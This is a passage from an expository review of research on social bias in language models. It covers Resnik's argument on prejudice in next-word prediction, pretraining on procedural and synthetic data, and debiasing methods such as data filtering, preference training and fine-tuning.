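where p is the word's share in human text and q is the probability the model gives it. Suppose that 90% of the pronouns in sentences about nurses are "she" and the rest are "he". A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, while a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of about 0.47 bits, so training favours the second model. The figures would be the same if the words were "key" and "handle" in sentences about opening doors.

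### Three facts about nurses

Resnik's main example is a set of three statements, all of them statistically true in America today:

- Nurses are healthcare workers.
- Nurses tend to wear blue clothes at work.
- Nurses tend to wear dresses on formal occasions.

Resnik regards working in healthcare as part of what "nurse" means. The association between nurses and blue clothes is contingent, since nurses could just as well wear green, but nobody minds if an agent uses blue clothes to find a nurse. The association between nurses and dresses is also contingent, yet in many contexts it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. A language model learns all three associations the same way, from which words appear together.

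When the linguistics blog Language Log discussed the preprint in *Stochastic parrots extended*, one commenter objected that a statistically justified guess cannot be inappropriate. He cited British figures showing that 91% of nurses and midwives are women and that male consultant surgeons outnumber female ones by about eight to one. At those rates, a party of 100 nurses and 90 surgeons would include 91 female nurses and 10 female surgeons. A guest who assumed every woman was a nurse would be right about 90% of the time, but would be wrong about every female surgeon.

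Resnik replied with the example of a bank that refuses someone a loan because members of their group default more often. The bank uses P(default | group) when it could use P(default | group, income, savings, record), so it ignores everything about the person except their group. This is a good criticism of the bank, but it doesn't explain the difference between blue clothes and dresses, because someone who identifies a nurse by blue clothes alone also ignores everything else about the person. Resnik says this is acceptable for some groups and not for others, and another commenter asked why. The reason can't be found in the probabilities, which supports Resnik's claim that they don't distinguish acceptable patterns from unacceptable ones.

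### A formula that runs backwards

Resnik defines bias in the neutral sense as

B = 1 / D(P(o|a) ‖ P(o))

P(o) is the probability of each output when the system ignores its input, and P(o|a) is the probability given the input a. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P · log₂(P/Q)

D is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the hospital agent needs a nurse and stops a woman 90% of the time when it has no other information about the people in front of it. It then encounters a man whose badge says "nurse" next to a woman without a badge. If it stops the man 90% of the time, D is about 2.5 bits and B is 0.4. If it ignores the badge, D is 0 and B is infinite. B is therefore higher the less an agent responds to evidence.

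The definition of harmful bias has the same form:

Bₕ = 1 / D(P(o|r_f(a)) ‖ P(o|r_n(a)))

Here r_f(a) is the system's representation of the input, and r_n(a) is the same representation without the information that the system should not use, such as race or sex. Suppose a man and a woman are equally good candidates, so a system without information about their sex recommends each of them half the time. The table shows what happens when the system has that information.

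| How often the system recommends the man | D, in bits | Bₕ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Infinite |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The system that ignores sex completely gets the highest possible score for harmful bias, and the score falls as discrimination increases. The formula is the same in Resnik's 2024 preprint and in the published article. Removing the inverse would make the formula measure what Resnik describes. The mistake doesn't affect the main argument, which never uses the formula, and Resnik says the definition isn't meant to be definitive.

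*AMBEDKAR* (2025) defines bias without an inverse, as a systematic deviation from a reference distribution of fair responses. Either way, somebody must first decide which responses are fair or which information is forbidden. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out that a law can set such a standard for a hiring decision, but nothing sets one for general uses of a language model, such as writing a story about a nurse. Even in hiring, r_n(a) would be hard to construct, because clues such as dialect can reveal an applicant's race.

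### Learning a distinction that nobody labels

Models learn to tell nouns from verbs, even though the training objective doesn't label them, because doing so helps predict the next word. They could learn norms the same way, since human text contains many complaints, apologies and court rulings about prejudice. A model continuing "They turned her down because she was pregnant, which was" will do better if it has learned that people call this unfair or illegal.

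Resnik's last premise can therefore be true even if models can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable patterns. It implies only that pretraining does not reward a model for acting on that distinction. If the text is a sexist joke about nurses, the most accurate continuation may well be another stereotype.

The premise about hidden structure is also stronger than the argument needs, because prejudice can get into systems that capture much less of what goes on in writers' heads, such as the word embeddings that Caliskan and colleagues tested. In the later commentary *Are language models models?*, Resnik calls it an overstatement to treat language models as models of human cognition. That casts some doubt on the premise, though a model could capture parts of what writers think without being a good theory of the mind.

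In a note on the preprint, Stephen Downes questioned whether models are unable to separate facts about meaning from statistical generalisations. Resnik responds in the published article, admitting that he has no proof and asking critics for a convincing counterargument or valid evidence. A model's answers to direct questions would not be enough evidence, because covert bias can remain even when the answers look fair.

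The most impressive results on norms do not settle the matter by that standard. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. 555 Americans rated how appropriate some of them were, from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96%.

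The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average rating while the participants gave their own opinions. The models also had further training after pretraining, so prediction alone may not explain their success. They made some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 gave waving to a friend in one's own room a 3.0, while people gave it 7.7.

Knowledge of American norms may not carry over to other places. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies and found the weaknesses its title describes. Some norms may also leave little trace in writing. *Reading the Room* (2026) notes that people often enforce norms through silence or avoidance, and finds that models have particular difficulty learning arbitrary rules of this kind by observation.

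### Looking inside the models

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's answers by examining its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this for seven models, each before and after fine-tuning. They used a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of these they calculated a direction:

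direction = average hidden state for scenarios about it − average for other scenarios

They then gave the models Reddit posts and measured how far each post's hidden state lay along each direction. These measurements matched the moral labels people had given the posts. The directions already existed after pretraining, and fine-tuning changed only some of them. Adding a direction to a model's hidden state also shifted its moral judgements, so the models were using this information.

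Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, came closer to testing whether models can tell right from wrong than work on telling posts about care from posts about loyalty. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by a word or so, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one, and kept 227 pairs after five people had checked them. In each of 14 models, seven of them without fine-tuning, they found ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that strongly affected the moral verdict. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a separate test of moral judgement, removing these heads reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads.

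The same heads contributed about as much to judgements of rudeness, imprudence and bad reasoning as to moral ones. They also responded when something good or bad happened to someone and nobody was responsible. They seem to be part of a general system for evaluation, though other information in the models identified which standard applied. When asked which standard applied to a phrase, the models favoured the checkers' answer 81–92% of the time.

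These results are evidence against the claim that text prediction gives a model no basis for normative distinctions. But mocking a child is an act described in the text, while taking a woman for a nurse is an inference made by the model. A model could recognise that the mockery is wrong without noticing anything wrong with its own inference. A test of Resnik's example would compare guessing people's jobs from their work clothes with guessing them from their sex, in a model that has only been pretrained.

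A king is male by definition, whereas a salesperson is male only by stereotype. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) provides more direct evidence on this distinction. It tested Llama models for both kinds of gender, using prompts such as "The king laughed because" and "The salesperson laughed because". In Llama 2 13B, a few dimensions encoded much of the factual gender, while stereotypical gender was spread over hundreds.

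In one layer, the researchers erased 712 dimensions and kept 12, which removed 99.6% of the stereotype signal, as measured by covariance, but also 69.4% of the factual signal. The remaining 12 dimensions held about 31% of the factual signal and almost none of the stereotype signal, so the model did distinguish the two, contrary to what Resnik says about representations. However, most of the factual signal overlapped with the stereotype signal.

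### Knowing a norm without following it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, separated knowledge of toxicity from toxic behaviour by varying the training data of small models. They pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on the same amount of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan posts wrote more toxic text. However, simple classifiers using the models' hidden states also recognised toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained on the most 4chan posts than in the one trained on none (p = 0.0002).

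Prediction alone thus produced both a clearer concept of toxicity and more toxic behaviour. This would be expected if the objective rewards a model for representing the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text but not for acting on it. However, open abuse is easier to recognise than an unfair inference, so the result may not extend to covert bias.

Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily teach a model to tell acceptable patterns from unacceptable ones. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, which score answers during training on human feedback. They preferred actions that followed unstated moral norms 88–95% of the time. Yet all five preferred sentences with gender stereotypes to sentences that went against them, and four preferred sentences with stereotypes about occupations. For religion, all five leaned against the stereotype.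 Since the models could evidently recognise norms, a lack of social knowledge is unlikely to explain the preferences for stereotypes.

Other papers disagree about where the bias lies. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that a user's race and gender changed models' internal estimates of the user's expertise even when their answers showed no effect. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found nearly the reverse for factual knowledge. When users mentioned their religion or education, the models' answers changed but their internal knowledge stayed stable. These findings could both be right because the papers measured different things. Bias may already be present in a model's internal estimate of a user but distort facts only when the model generates an answer for that user.

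Models can also confuse what is usual with what is desirable. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that models' answers shift from statistically likely values towards ideal ones. For example, an agent might base its estimate of how often staff wash their hands partly on how often they should. A model must have learned something about both the usual and the desirable to make this mistake.

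Resnik might reply that such findings are not enough, because confidence in a system's safety should rest on understanding how it works as well as on tests. That demand is reasonable, and research on hidden states partly meets it. He also concedes that he found hardly any systematic studies of harm caused by biased language models outside the laboratory. But he compares the models to a new drug, where signs of possible harm are enough to delay release.

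Resnik answers the objection that people are biased too by saying that developers can change a model's design, and that people have long experience of dealing with human prejudice. Some reviewers thought his thesis was obvious, since nobody has a "view from nowhere". He sympathises with them but wants developers to state and defend their norms. His conclusion assumes, for example, that models learn only from a huge, unselected mass of text, which may change.

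### Would physics survive the cure?

Resnik thinks human feedback has limits, partly because the usual method penalises a model for drifting too far from its pretrained version. He would rather change what models represent. As a starting point, he suggests separating a word's standing meaning, which stays stable for long periods, from what it conveys in a particular context. The standing meaning of "nurse" doesn't include gender, so a system that made this separation could treat the link between "nurse" and "she" as a fact about society.

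Most of what an agent needs to know about causes and objects is not part of any word's meaning. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four ways of chilling a drink. Using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible and using "yesterday" is inconceivable. Only the last fails because of what the words mean, since fire fails because of the laws of nature, which could have been different. An agent that relied only on word meanings might know that a key is for opening locks, but not that a key left in a drawer will still be there an hour later.

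Models already make part of this distinction. Lepori and colleagues found directions in the hidden states that distinguished the four categories, most reliably in models with at least 2 billion parameters. As OLMo 2 trained, inconceivable events separated from the others first, and improbable events separated from impossible ones last. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that the probabilities models give to sentences also fall from one category to the next. But "yesterday" is an extreme case. It breaks a basic requirement of the sentence, so recognising it is easier than knowing whether healthcare belongs to the definition of a nurse.

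Resnik imagines rules that would forbid using a certain category of information to draw inferences about a given thing. He does not propose discarding contingent knowledge, and such rules would still allow inferences about physics and the blue work clothes. But separating meaning from association would not determine which associations to forbid, and some facts that are true by definition also need restrictions.

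| | Acceptable basis for a decision | Unacceptable basis for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| True by meaning | Looking for a nurse among the healthcare workers | Rejecting an applicant who mentions being a grandmother, because a grandmother is a woman |
| True as things are | Keeping a drink away from the fire if it should stay cold | Taking a woman at a party for a nurse because most nurses are women |

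Prejudice can also be part of a word's meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses words that seem purely descriptive but contain a value judgement, such as "obesity", which carries assumptions about discipline and worth. When an employer asks a model for the most "qualified" candidate, the model picks among several contested meanings, and its choice may look like a plain reading of the word.

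Even labeling every fact correctly would not be enough, because a fact can be fair to use when ordering uniforms but unfair to use when shortlisting applicants. Resnik's rules could allow for this because they can specify both the goal of an inference and the information it uses. This makes them more promising than the distinction between meaning and association that he wants to base them on.

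## Can agents get useful structure without human text?

If agents could learn useful structure from data that mention no people, such as strings of brackets, at least some of the helpful biases could be separated from the prejudices in human text. Several groups have tried this, though the first well-known result seemed to favour human text.

### Wikipedia and hopping robots

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recordings of earlier behaviour and cannot try anything out for itself. One method, the decision transformer, treats a recording much as a language model treats a sentence. The recording becomes a sequence of states, actions and returns-to-go, where the return-to-go at step n is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

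R̂ₙ = rₙ + rₙ₊₁ + … + r_N

If the rewards in a three-step recording are 2, 0 and 3, the returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. The network learns to predict each action from everything before it, including the current return-to-go. After training, a user who wants good behaviour enters a high return-to-go, and the network predicts the actions that usually go with it.

Predicting the next action in a recording resembles predicting the next word in a text, so *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid et al., 2022) trained a network on Wikipedia first and then on recordings of simulated robots that hop, walk or run. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the average score rose from 74.7 without pretraining to 78.3 with Wikipedia. Starting from the language model GPT-2 raised it to 80.1. Language pretraining also made training three to six times faster, while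 pretraining on images failed, so language seemed to provide a benefit that images did not.

The evidence had weaknesses. Reid and colleagues trained each agent only three times, and for agents without pretraining, they reused scores from earlier papers. They also reported the best score an agent reached at any point in training, which a developer could find only by testing the agent.

In *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) added a fourth robot, trained every agent 20 times and averaged the scores from the end of training. They also replaced Wikipedia with sequences from a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before it. They set the probabilities of moving between the chain's 100 tokens at random, so the sequences were unrelated to robots or any other subject.

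| Pretraining | Average score on 12 sets of recordings |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Tokens chosen completely at random | 71.3 |
| Markov chain, each token depending on the previous one | 73.6 |
| Markov chain, each token depending on the previous five | 71.8 |

Even random tokens did slightly better than Wikipedia. The chain with longer dependencies, which is a little more like language, did no better than the simple one. Synthetic data also helped a different algorithm that does not use a transformer, raising its average from 78.0 to 84.9.

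Wang and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia's benefit did not come from special properties of language. Random tokens and Wikipedia could help in different ways, but there is now little reason to think that the content of Wikipedia teaches a model how to make a robot hop.

The experiment isn't good evidence for other sources of structure either, because random tokens have no structure to pass on. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining simply made the later training go more smoothly. The experiment also doesn't undermine the earlier results on exploration. Those agents benefited from a language model's common sense about trees and zombies, and people write a lot about what to do with trees but very little about how far to bend a knee.

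Language may also help more when there are few recordings to learn from. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues for using language models partly on the grounds that they can learn new tasks from a few examples. A network trained on random tokens would not have this ability.

### Brackets before English

A better test uses data that do have structure, then checks whether the benefit disappears without it. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, did this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. They trained transformers on such strings before training them on English web text. One of the languages consists of correctly nested brackets, such as

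( [ { } ] )

After ( [ {, a model may open another bracket, but it may close only the curly one, which was opened last. It may then close the square one, and then the round one. English has similar dependencies. In "the key that the porters left opens the cupboard", "left" belongs with "porters" and "opens" with "key", so the sentence has the form ( [ ] ). A model that matched each verb with the nearest noun would write "open" to agree with "porters".

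In a looser version of this language, every bracket has to close but the pairs may cross, as in ( [ { ] ) }. Checking such a string is simpler because it only requires counting the open brackets of each type, not tracking their order. Swiss German has sentences whose dependencies cross in this way.

The looser version worked best. A model with a billion parameters that started with these brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that an identical model without them reached after 1.63 billion. The saving is

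1 − 1.10/1.63 ≈ 33%

Only about 0.03 billion of the tokens were brackets, so each one replaced about 17 tokens of English.

In smaller models, random strings made the later loss worse, so the benefit did not come only from smoother training. Strings that imitated which brackets tend to follow which, but broke the rule, helped less than strings that obeyed it. The models also seemed to reuse what they had learned. Hu and colleagues identified the half of a model's attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, those heads alone predicted English better than a random half did.

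More brackets helped only up to a point, after which they made the model worse at English. Grammar improved overall, but the models got worse at some types of sentence. Strings that repeat themselves, such as 123123, did not lower the loss, even though they also follow an exact rule.

### What simple programs teach

Brackets are one kind of procedural data, which is data that an explicit algorithm generates. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from synthetic data in the usual sense, which a trained model writes. The distinction matters here because text that a language model writes about nurses could pass on whatever the model has learned about them.

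In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), very small transformers learned from one simple program at a time. One program removed duplicates, turning 1 2 2 into 1 2. Another simulated a stack, a memory that returns the newest item first. Its input 1 2 3 P means "store 1, 2 and 3, then remove the newest", and the correct output is 2 1, the remaining items from newest to oldest. A third was a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each on or off, that all update together by a fixed rule.

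The researchers then trained the transformers on other tasks. The table shows their accuracy in percent, depending on which parts of the pretrained network the researchers kept.

| Pretraining | Finding an item in a list | Addition | Addition with the digits reversed | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing duplicates (whole network) | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
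| Removing duplicates (attention layers only) | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Cellular automaton (whole network) | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention layers from removing duplicates, other layers from the automaton | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

Learning to remove duplicates made the network better at sorting but much worse at reversed addition. Structure learned without human text can therefore still be wrong for the task. Assembling a network from two sources avoided most of the drop in performance.

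When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the procedural sequences, accuracy fell to what it would have been without pretraining. Shinnick and colleagues found that procedural data were better preparation for multiplication than ordinary web text.

Jiang and colleagues also trained models on procedural data before normal pretraining. After a few million procedural tokens, the models needed only 55% of the English text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the same loss as models trained without procedural data. These models were small. The researchers still saw improvements at 1.3 billion parameters, but current commercial models are far larger.

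### Choosing a prior on purpose

People who train a model on brackets hope that the training will give it a useful bias. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, instead tried to choose the bias first and then put it into a network.

They first wrote the bias as a Bayesian prior over formal languages. Each language has a definition made from a few building blocks. For example, (AB)+ means "one or more copies of AB", so it covers AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Phrases such as "under the vase on the table in the library" repeat in a similar way. The prior gives higher probability to shorter definitions. If each extra block halved the probability, a definition with two blocks would be four times as likely as one with four.

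The next step was to draw thousands of languages from the prior, so that simple ones appeared most often. The network then practised learning them, a procedure called meta-learning. For each language, a copy of the network trains on some of the strings and takes a test on others. In the simplest case, with one training step, the copy's parameters are

θ′ = θ − α · ∇L_train(θ)

where θ stands for the original network's parameters, ∇L_train is the direction in which the training error rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. The original then changes according to how well the copy did on the test:

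θ ← θ − β · ∇L_test(θ′)

where ∇ is taken with respect to the original parameters and β is another step size. The copy is thrown away. After many rounds, the original has parameters from which a few examples are enough to learn a new language of this sort.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 formal languages it had not practised. It needed about as many examples as a Bayesian program that searches for definitions directly, and about a tenth as many as an ordinary network. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days.

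Unlike the Bayesian program, the network could also learn from 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children. It was scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. With all the data, the prior lowered perplexity only slightly, from 19.75 to 19.67. For a much smaller network trained on one thirty-second of the data, it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. The prior also helped the network handle sentences with several nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

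Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) dispute that the network had acquired the chosen prior. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, they found that practice on languages chosen without favouring simple ones worked just as well. Practice on a single language could help as much as practice on 5,000 if that language required something useful, such as counting. The advantage disappeared in a type of network that cannot count. They therefore think the network acquires mechanisms such as counters rather than a general preference for simple rules.

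*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that the method only gives the network a good starting point, whereas a prior in the usual sense keeps influencing a learner for as long as it learns. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language early. When Well and colleagues continued the training, the network began to memorise its examples and became worse at predicting new strings.

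They also tested the network on the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, where the number of b's must equal the number of a's. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 a's, the network got a perfect score on the original test, which used the 25 most common strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 a's. For longer strings, it predicted the end too early. The Bayesian program had found the rule, which works for any length.

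The failure would hardly ever appear in ordinary use. In this experiment, each string had a one-in-three chance of stopping after each pair, so the probability of more than 38 a's is (2/3)³⁸, or about one in 5 million. The failure still shows that the network had not learned the rule itself. An engineer who chooses a prior this way may get a bias that resembles the prior on common cases but differs from it on rare ones.

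This dispute is about how precisely an engineer can choose a bias. Neither group of critics denies that the network gained something useful from strings that don't describe people. Human assumptions still influenced the result somewhat, because researchers chose the building blocks with human language in mind. The program abstractions in the tile game had a similar human influence, since they drew on boards that people had shaped.

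### What brackets leave out

None of this training would get the hospital agent into the store room. Brackets and simple programs teach nesting, counting, copying and memory. A network that can track an open bracket may more easily track a key through a long report, but brackets don't teach it the connection between keys and doors. The cellular automaton comes closer to teaching causality, because each row of cells determines the next, but the network only observes the rows and never changes a cell to test the effect.

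Most of these models also went on to train on human text. If a model reaches the same loss with 55% of the text, it predicts that text equally well on average, probably including the pronouns after "nurse". Using less text may leave its prejudices much as they were. Hu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues measured loss and various skills but not prejudice, so this is a guess. The saving could still help a developer who wants to filter human text, because they could discard more of the worst text and still have enough for training.

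### Simulating the world instead of reading about it

Knowledge of keys and doors could also come from a model of the physical world. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum argues that intelligence begins with such models and that language comes later. Young children and mice can predict the effects of their actions in new situations without having read anything. He thinks today's AI systems are wrongly built with language as the source of thinking and everything else as a tool.

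His main example is a program that judges whether a tower of blocks will fall. It reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, then runs a rough physics simulation like the ones in video games. The program was never trained on towers with known outcomes. It could also answer new questions, such as whether bumping a table would knock more red or yellow blocks onto the floor. Its answers to both kinds of question closely matched people's.

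A language model can turn a description into such a simulation. Given a sentence about tall stacks of red blocks in the middle of a table and short stacks at its edge, the model translates it into a probabilistic program, which is code that can represent uncertainty. The prediction comes from running this program several times to get the probability of each outcome. Tenenbaum reports that this method predicted people's answers almost as well as simulations based on pictures did.

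If people misjudge a tower, though, the best model of their judgement will reproduce the error, so a simulation with accurate physics could be more useful to an agent.

Tenenbaum acknowledges the larger problem that scientists wrote at least part of the code for each successful model. Simulating blocks is also much easier than simulating a hospital, where an agent has to know about shifts, locked cupboards and who may open them. The case that language models need outside help with world models has also weakened, now that GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

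To cover more situations, Tenenbaum and his colleagues have built a prototype that writes a small world model for each new problem. In one test, it read the results of canoe races and estimated how strong each athlete was. A language model supplied the background knowledge, including the assumption that stronger athletes probably try harder.

This lets human text back in, so an assumption that women paddle more slowly could enter the program in the same way, and the simulation would apply it consistently. But the program's assumptions are written in code, so an engineer could find that line and delete it, which is much harder when an assumption is spread over billions of parameters.

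## Can training on human text keep the structure and remove the harmful biases?

Developers can't remove a prejudice from a language model by deleting a line of code, so they change the model's training text, fine-tune it, edit its internal representations or reward it for correct answers. Several of these methods have reduced prejudice while only slightly reducing general ability. They work best on biases that someone has already identified and measured. Training on human feedback often leaves covert bias as strong as before.

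### Changing the text

Testing a change to the training text takes a lot of computing, because each version requires pretraining another model. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, cut the processor time from over 500 hours to about 30 by using small models that learn to fill in missing words. The models train on 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have heard.

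The bias tests use pairs of sentences, one of which fits a stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no preference. Trhlik and colleagues also averaged several tests of grammar and world knowledge into a single ability score. Bias and ability correlated at 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones, so models that had learned more from their text were usually more prejudiced. The researchers then changed the text to see whether they could reduce bias without reducing ability.

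| Change to the text | Bias | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a copy of each gendered sentence with the genders swapped | Clearly lower | Lower at first, almost the same in the end |
| Adding as many copies of random sentences | Slightly lower | Same drop as with swapped copies |
| Randomly swapping references to race and gender | Lower than with swapped copies | Slightly higher |
| Deleting toxic sentences | Significantly lower | Slightly lower |
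| Deleting as many harmless sentences | Smaller reduction | Same drop as with toxic sentences |
| Having a language model rewrite toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

Removing stereotypes can therefore reduce bias without itself harming ability, at least in small models. Copying or deleting random sentences reduced ability just as much, so the loss came from disturbing the text, not from losing the stereotypes. Rewriting may have had little effect on bias because the model that rewrote the text added its own biases. These tests measure only associations. The models are too small to make realistic decisions or discuss their views, so the experiment cannot show whether any bias became covert.

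Deleting toxic sentences works because each one is objectionable by itself. "The nurse picked up her bag" is unobjectionable, but a model trained on 90 sentences like it and ten with "his" learns that nurses are usually women. Swapping the genders in some of these sentences balances the proportions, but it also removes an accurate statistic that a hospital's agent could use when ordering uniforms.

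A filter can be more precise if it removes words instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models and found that removing individual tokens did this with less damage to other abilities than removing documents. The result may not carry over to prejudice, because medical vocabulary is easier to recognise than a skewed proportion of pronouns.

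Filters can also remove text about the people they are meant to protect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters it found in them. The filters reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups even less represented in the data. For example, a nurse's account of racist abuse may contain the same slurs as the abuse, so a filter may remove it too.

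Removing all the worst text may even make a model harder to correct later. Li and colleagues pretrained models with varying amounts of text from 4chan, then tried to make them less toxic using preference training and steering. Steering adds a fixed vector to some of a model's hidden states to push them away from toxicity. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

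| Pretraining text | No correction | Preference training | Weak steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 38.9 | 36.3 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 27.5 | 16.3 |

With weak steering, the two models predicted ordinary web text almost equally well. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text. Li and colleagues think a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity in much the same direction as unrelated things, so steering against toxicity disturbs those things too. This is consistent with the results on deleting toxic sentences, because the model trained on 4chan was more toxic before correction. The experiment did not test covert bias.

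### What the feedback objective protects

Training on human feedback usually maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x))

x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the score from the reward model. π is the model in training, and π₀ is the same model before this stage. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time with natural logarithms, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from π₀. Without this penalty, a model can start producing odd text that happens to score well and lose much of what it learned in pretraining.

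The penalty protects prejudices for the same reason. The best possible policy under this objective is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

so the ratio between two answers changes only if their rewards differ. Suppose that before this training the hospital agent calls a nurse "she" nine times for every "he", and tries a key nine times for every time it tries a crowbar. If the reward model has no preference in either case, both ratios stay at 9 to 1. To make either ratio even, the reward model would have to score the rarer answer higher by β · ln 9, or about 2.2β. The formula contains nothing that distinguishes nurses from keys.

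Training with a reward model may not remove harmful biases either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models have stereotypes similar to those of language models, though each reward model tested had different ones.

The objective also covers only the prompts used in training, which are more likely to include questions about race than lists of words to pair up. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of prompt on two versions of Llama 3 70B, one only pretrained and one trained further to be helpful and safe. Direct prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver". Indirect prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

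| Prompt | Unbiased score | Pretraining only | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Covert bias therefore rose as overt bias fell. The researchers examined the hidden states of a smaller Llama 3 and found that the further training had made the model represent "black" and "white" in the indirect prompts as colours. They suggest that its safety training takes effect only when the model identifies the subject as race.

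This explanation also makes the result harder to interpret. If the model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect colour symbolism more than racial bias. When the indirect prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the further-trained model gave the biased answer only 38.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues count any association that someone could plausibly read as racial. That is a reasonable standard for text that people will see, but the results are weaker evidence of how the model would treat a job applicant.

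*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tracked bias in two small Llama 3.2 models during this kind of training. Overt bias fell steadily, almost to zero in the larger model, while covert bias stayed within the same range. The two papers differ on whether covert bias rises, but it did not fall in either. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) notes that safety training also guards against some kinds of bias better than others.

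### Fine-tuning against a chosen bias

Developers can also fine-tune a model against a particular stereotype, but they first have to choose a target. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) describes fine-tuning towards either equal proportions or real-world ones. Neither target lowered the average score of DistilBERT, a small model, on a set of language tasks. The score was 0.79 before fine-tuning, 0.79 with equal proportions and 0.80 with real-world ones.

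*BiasFreeBench* (2025) compared several methods for reducing bias and found that training on pairs of better and worse answers usually reduced bias more than imitating good answers alone. Task Vector, which edits a model's parameters directly, reduced bias further but also lowered general ability. A method that combined rewards for helpfulness and safety often did badly, perhaps because the helpfulness reward made the model less likely to answer "unknown" when a question about two people did not contain enough information.

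Claims about how much debiasing harms a model's language ability can depend on who makes them. *BiasEdit* (2025) reports that its editing method has little or no effect on language ability. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) compared that method with its own and reports that BiasEdit significantly lowered language scores in every model, while its own method changed them by at most 1.42 points. An independent comparison would be more convincing than either paper's results.

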